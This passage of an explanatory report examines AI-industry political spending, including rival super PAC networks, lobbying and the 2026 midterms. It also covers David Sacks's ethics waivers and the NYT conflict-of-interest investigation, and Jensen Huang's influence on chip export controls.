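The headline of Kang's article calls Public First Action a "Super PAC Group". More precisely, it is a nonprofit tied to three super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. The distinction matters because the nonprofit is a dark money group, so unlike the super PACs, it doesn't have to disclose its donors. Anthropic chose to announce its own gift. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google and other AI companies had also given, but the public can't check this.

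A spokesman told CNBC that Anthropic's $20 million could go only toward educating the public about AI policy, not toward political purposes. The New Jersey advertisement could arguably qualify as education, because it asked people to contact Gottheimer rather than to vote for or against him. Even with this restriction, if Anthropic pays for the education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic gave another $20 million in late July, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*.

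Leading the Future had much more at the time of Kang's article, having raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Besides Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, its donors included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. In the first quarter of 2026 it raised another $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. It also sent $13 million to affiliated committees, so adding up every committee's receipts would count that money twice.

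Meta runs a separate operation aimed at the states. Issue One (2025) named two super PACs, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, for which the company had pledged "tens of millions of dollars". The Times later reported the sum as $65 million. Theodore Schleifer, rather than Kang, covers super PACs for the newspaper. He was her co-author on the Sacks investigation.

### What each side says the money is for

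Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, told CNBC that the country soon needs a "broad, national, consistent framework" because the technology is young and spreading fast. He and his co-leader Zac Moffatt also say light regulation is necessary for the economy and to compete with China. Vlasto denied that the group opposes state laws as such, and cited its support for New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law.

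Carson argues that powerful models carry real dangers and that companies can't release them "with no government concern". He also said that if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law, preempting state laws would be a natural part of the constitutional order. Both sides therefore accept some federal law and some state laws, but they disagree about how much a federal law must contain before it replaces the states' rules.

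Public First Action, which favors regulation, had raised $80 million by June, but Leading the Future and Meta, on the other side, had far more between them. Outside critics often describe the spending as one-sided. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which exaggerates the imbalance in election money.

### Whether the money bought results

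Lobbying budgets are a poor guide to which companies get what they want from Washington. Nvidia raised its spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, and that year President Trump first relaxed and then lifted the ban on selling its advanced chips to China. But Nvidia's chief executive also met Trump several times, and the lobbying totals don't distinguish the effect of those meetings from the effect of the money. Meta spent more than five times as much as Nvidia and failed to get the ban on state AI laws, a priority for the company. Anthropic's record spending did not protect it from the Commerce Department.

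Elections are a more direct test because they have clear winners. CNBC found that the two networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet had theirs. Public First Action's candidates had won 10 of 11 races.

These records are weak evidence of influence, because a group can choose candidates who were likely to win anyway. Public First Action's super PACs spent about $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and $250,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, both incumbents. When both networks win nearly all their races, the most likely explanation is that both chose candidates who were already favored.

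The Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District was different because the two networks spent on opposite sides. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had helped lead the push for the RAISE Act. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future supported the weaker law but spent about $8 million against Bores, in large part because he had pushed for the stronger one. According to Earle, groups linked to Anthropic spent $10 million to help Bores, including $3 million that Public First Action gave to a PAC supporting him. Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

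Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but that doesn't mean its spending caused his defeat. If both estimates are right, the AI groups supporting Bores spent more. The attacks may have worked better than the support, or the two may have cancelled out and left voters to decide on other grounds.

The spending could also influence legislators without changing the result of any election. Legislators who saw a group spend $8 million against the sponsor of a state safety law may hesitate to sponsor one themselves. CNBC compared the AI groups to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent $200 million on the 2024 elections before Congress passed a major law on stablecoins. That sequence is consistent with the idea that large spending makes legislators cautious, but doesn't prove it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comparable law for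 the AI industry.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November midterms. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, despite having more money, and that the pro-safety groups did well. It also found little sign that AI had decided votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures. The groups' records may therefore reflect their candidates' party more than their spending. Transformer expected strong AI legislation to become much more likely in the new Congress, although any bill would still need Trump's signature.

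## Technology figures' influence on federal AI policy

Lobbying disclosures and election filings don't show the influence of people who work in the White House or can meet the president. David Sacks advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had no government post in 2025 but saw Trump several times.

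The fullest account of Sacks's role is the investigation that Kang and four New York Times colleagues published on November 30, 2025. TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’* also lists five bylines for the roughly 4,000-word article. The byline doesn't show who reported which part, so the findings are credited here to all five reporters.

### What the reporters found

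The reporters counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's filings, including stakes he holds through Craft, and classed 449 of them, or 63%, as companies tied to AI. These counts don't measure the value of his stakes, and one large stake could be worth more than hundreds of small ones. The reporters also relied on how companies describe themselves, and by late 2025 an accounting software startup could call itself an AI company if it had added a chatbot.

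They then linked Sacks to policies that could help these companies or his associates. According to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025), these included his push to ease limits on chip exports and his part in a large deal to supply AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. The Times estimated that Nvidia and other chipmakers could gain up to $200 billion in new sales. Sacks also backed the GENIUS Act, which stood to benefit one of Craft's companies. The law covers stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar.

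The AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped write, gave the industry much of what it had asked for. Trump presented it in July 2025 at a Washington forum co-hosted by *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks hosts with three other investors. The reporters saw a proposal to charge sponsors $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events. Two people told them that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, stepped in to stop the podcast from being the only host.

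Sacks's lawyers replied that the Times had falsely implied that the podcast was trying to make money from the forum. They said he had given up any podcast revenue tied to AI or crypto companies. That answers part of the concern, but a forum with the president can also enlarge a podcast's audience, which helps it sell tickets and attract advertisers from other industries.

### What the waivers allowed

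Sacks could hold both jobs because he was a special government employee, a status the law limits to 130 days of work in any 365-day period. He had said he wanted to split his time evenly between Washington and Silicon Valley. A working year has about 260 days, so a half-time job would bring him to about the limit.

Although such employees face looser ethics rules, Sacks was still subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest law, which bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. To avoid a violation, an official can sell the investment, stay out of the matter or obtain an ethics waiver. Sacks sold some investments and received waivers that let him keep others.

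Fortune (2025) reported in March that he and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. In June, Axios (2025) reported, citing a White House memo, that he was selling his stakes in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta.

White House counsel David Warrington issued the crypto waiver, dated March 5, 2025. As quoted by The Lever, it covers "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. This meant Sacks could work on rules and policies for the whole industry even if they changed the value of his investments. The wording doesn't cover matters involving a single company, such as a government contract.

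Warrington had to find that the remaining investments were "not so substantial" that they were likely to affect Sacks's work. He did so because they made up a small part of Sacks's wealth. The private crypto companies that Sacks held through Craft came to less than 3.8% of his investment assets, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Judging investments by percentage permits larger conflicts for richer people. For someone with $1 billion in investments, 3.8% is $38 million. Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics for the actual total because the public had no way to check the percentage.

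Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the ethics waivers for Trump tech adviser David Sacks a "sham". In *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, she said the waivers lacked a rigorous, objective analysis and were meant to let Sacks profit from his position. She compared them to a presidential pardon given in advance.

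The comparison is apt, since a valid waiver removes the threat of prosecution for the work it covers. The word "sham" is harder to justify, because special government employees often receive waivers and Sacks did sell large holdings. Clark's best evidence is that the lawyer who judged whether Sacks's conflicts were small enough worked for the White House, which wanted to employ him. The lawyer made that decision a month after Trump had fired the ethics office's Senate-confirmed director.

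Sacks says that the ethics office approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. The crypto waiver, as Warren quotes it, records that the White House consulted the office, as the law requires, but leaves the decision to the White House's "sound discretion". That doesn't support his claim that the office approved it. The claim that the office found no conflicts is also odd, because someone without a conflict doesn't need a waiver.

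### How Sacks and his allies answered

Sacks's main objection was that the reporters had "strung together a bunch of anecdotes that don't support the headline", *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*. He said the Times had spent five months on the story and moved to a new accusation each time he disproved one. He also argued that the job had cost him money, because he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" in promising investments to take it.

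Sacks hired Clare Locke, a law firm that specializes in defamation, and publicly posted the four-page letter it wrote to the Times. The lawyers wrote that he had taken every step the ethics office thought necessary, and they denied that he had ever worked on AI policy without the required ethics clearance. They also accused the Times of playing down similar conflicts among Democrats who had been special government employees, including the Biden adviser Anita Dunn. If they are right about Dunn, that is a reason to tighten the rules for everyone, but it doesn't reduce Sacks's conflicts.

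The letter warned that continuing with the story would show "reckless disregard for the truth". That phrase comes from American defamation law, under which a public official must prove that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Protos' *David Sacks sends silly legal threat to the New York Times* mocked the lawyers for asking the newspaper to "abandon" rather than retract the article. The warning about continuing with the story suggests that they wrote the letter before the article came out, when that request would have made more sense.

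The lawyers did identify one mistake, saying that the Times had removed a reference to a dinner between Sacks and Huang that never took place. The removal seems to have happened while the reporters were checking their claims with Sacks, so it wasn't a published correction. The coverage of the dispute mentions no correction, retraction or lawsuit. A Times spokesperson said the newspaper remained confident in its reporting.

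Fortune (2025) reported that dozens of technology figures, including Sam Altman, defended Sacks. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, called the article "almost strategic sabotage" and said he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary". But Benioff is an old friend who has appeared on the podcast, according to TheWrap's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Slams NYT Over David Sacks Article*. Altman runs a company that Sacks's policies affect and that the Times is suing. Benioff's praise concerns Sacks's value to the country and does not address the reporters' facts.

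### Did Sacks have a financial interest?

He did, and this is the article's best-supported claim. It rests on his own filings and on waivers he would not otherwise have needed. In the crypto waiver, the White House acknowledged that his work could change the value of his investments.

Outsiders can't tell from those incomplete filings how large the interest was, or test his claim that the job cost him money. The $200 million in crypto sales includes Craft's holdings as well as his own, and whether selling lost him money depends on what the assets were worth afterward.

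### Did his policies help companies he held?

The evidence is mixed. The GENIUS Act is the clearest example because the reporters could name one Craft company that stood to gain from it. Light regulation of AI probably helps many of the 449 companies too, but it helps their competitors just as much.

The chip policies are a weaker example because they support the headline's claim about Sacks's "friends" better than its claim about "himself". Their main beneficiary was Nvidia, which the reporters presented as a winner from his policies, not as one of his investments. If chips are scarce, looser exports could even hurt some of Craft's startups, which would have to compete with foreign buyers for them.

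Sacks has a point about the headline, which states that he "is benefiting". The article concluded only that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit". The Times acknowledged that gaps in his filings made it hard to tell whether he had profited, so its evidence supports the article's wording but not the headline's.

### Did the interest cause the policies?

The reporters did not show this, and perhaps no one could. Sacks held similar views before he held public office. In 2023 he was among the most vocal supporters of a government rescue of Silicon Valley Bank, where many startups kept their money. His position could reflect sincere belief in the startup economy or his interests as an investor, since both favored a rescue.

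OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted policies that Sacks backed, and lobbied for the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. The White House had shelved the idea the first few times Sacks proposed it, according to Michigan Public, so he was not simply dictating policy. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a leading opponent of Sacks on AI, said Sacks's judgment was a bigger problem than his conflicts of interest.

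The lack of proof about Sacks's motives does little to help his defenders. The conflict-of-interest law bars officials with a financial stake from taking part at all, whatever their reasons for favoring a policy, because motives are so hard to prove. With a waiver in place, the public has to trust that Sacks would have given the same advice if he had owned no investments. Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* argued that nobody should have to rely on that trust, and called on him to resign.

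### The day count and Sacks's later role

Members of Congress had already begun asking whether Sacks had outstayed his appointment. In September 2025, Warren, six other Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders asked him how many days he had worked. In their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2025), they calculated that he would have reached the 130-day limit on July 25 if he had worked every business day. Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto czar.

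Under the ethics office's guidance, any day with more than trivial government work counts, wherever the person does it. A day in California with a few substantial White House calls would use up one of the 130 days. The lawmakers asked about this kind of work, but as members of the minority they couldn't force him to answer. Democrats will take over the committees and their subpoena power in January 2027, having won majorities in the November 2026 midterms.

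Sacks left the post on March 26, 2026, saying that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. He had started about 14 months earlier, and the Daily Signal explained that his 130 days in the role were not consecutive. Spread over that period, they come to about two days a week, which is few for someone who helped write the AI Action Plan and pressed for the order on state laws. It is possible, but only a list of the days he worked could confirm it.

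He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations but doesn't run policy. Even so, in September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" and quoted his view that fears about the technology were "becoming a panic". That month, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) called the alliance between Silicon Valley and Trump's movement "remarkably durable".

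Formal authority over AI policy went to other people. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reported that Wiles coordinated the administration's AI policy for eight months while chief of staff. In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, effectively became the new AI czar. He announced a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Clayton has a full-time government job, so he can't split his week with an investment firm as Sacks did.

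### Jensen Huang and the chip controls

Huang's influence raises a different problem, because no public filing shows what a private executive tells the president. His financial interest was obvious, since Nvidia makes money when it sells more chips, and he needed no waiver because he wasn't an official. Tripp Mickle and other Times reporters covered his access to Trump. Kang has no confirmed byline on those stories, although her December 2025 article on the industry's gains dealt with chips.

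In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export controls. Huang argued that such limits would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, and encourage developers there to stop relying on American technology. He met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would let H20 sales resume. In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue.

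Supporters of the controls reply that computing power is one of the few things Chinese AI developers lack, and that China's military can also use chips sold for commercial purposes. Anthropic, which buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, had asked for tighter controls. Both companies' positions suit their businesses, so readers can't judge which is right from self-interest alone.

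Nvidia also fought the controls in Congress. It opposed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, and denied that its foreign sales left American customers short of chips. Lawmakers left the proposal out of the annual defense bill in December 2025.

The timing of the H20 decision suggests that Huang's access mattered. The case is more direct than the one against Sacks because Huang asked for a particular change and Nvidia got it soon afterward. But Sacks was making a similar argument inside the White House, and the administration was negotiating with China over trade at the time. Either could have led Trump to the decision without Huang. In March 2026 Huang also gained a formal advisory role when the White House named him to the science and technology council that Sacks now co-chairs. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Marc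 Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz joined it too.
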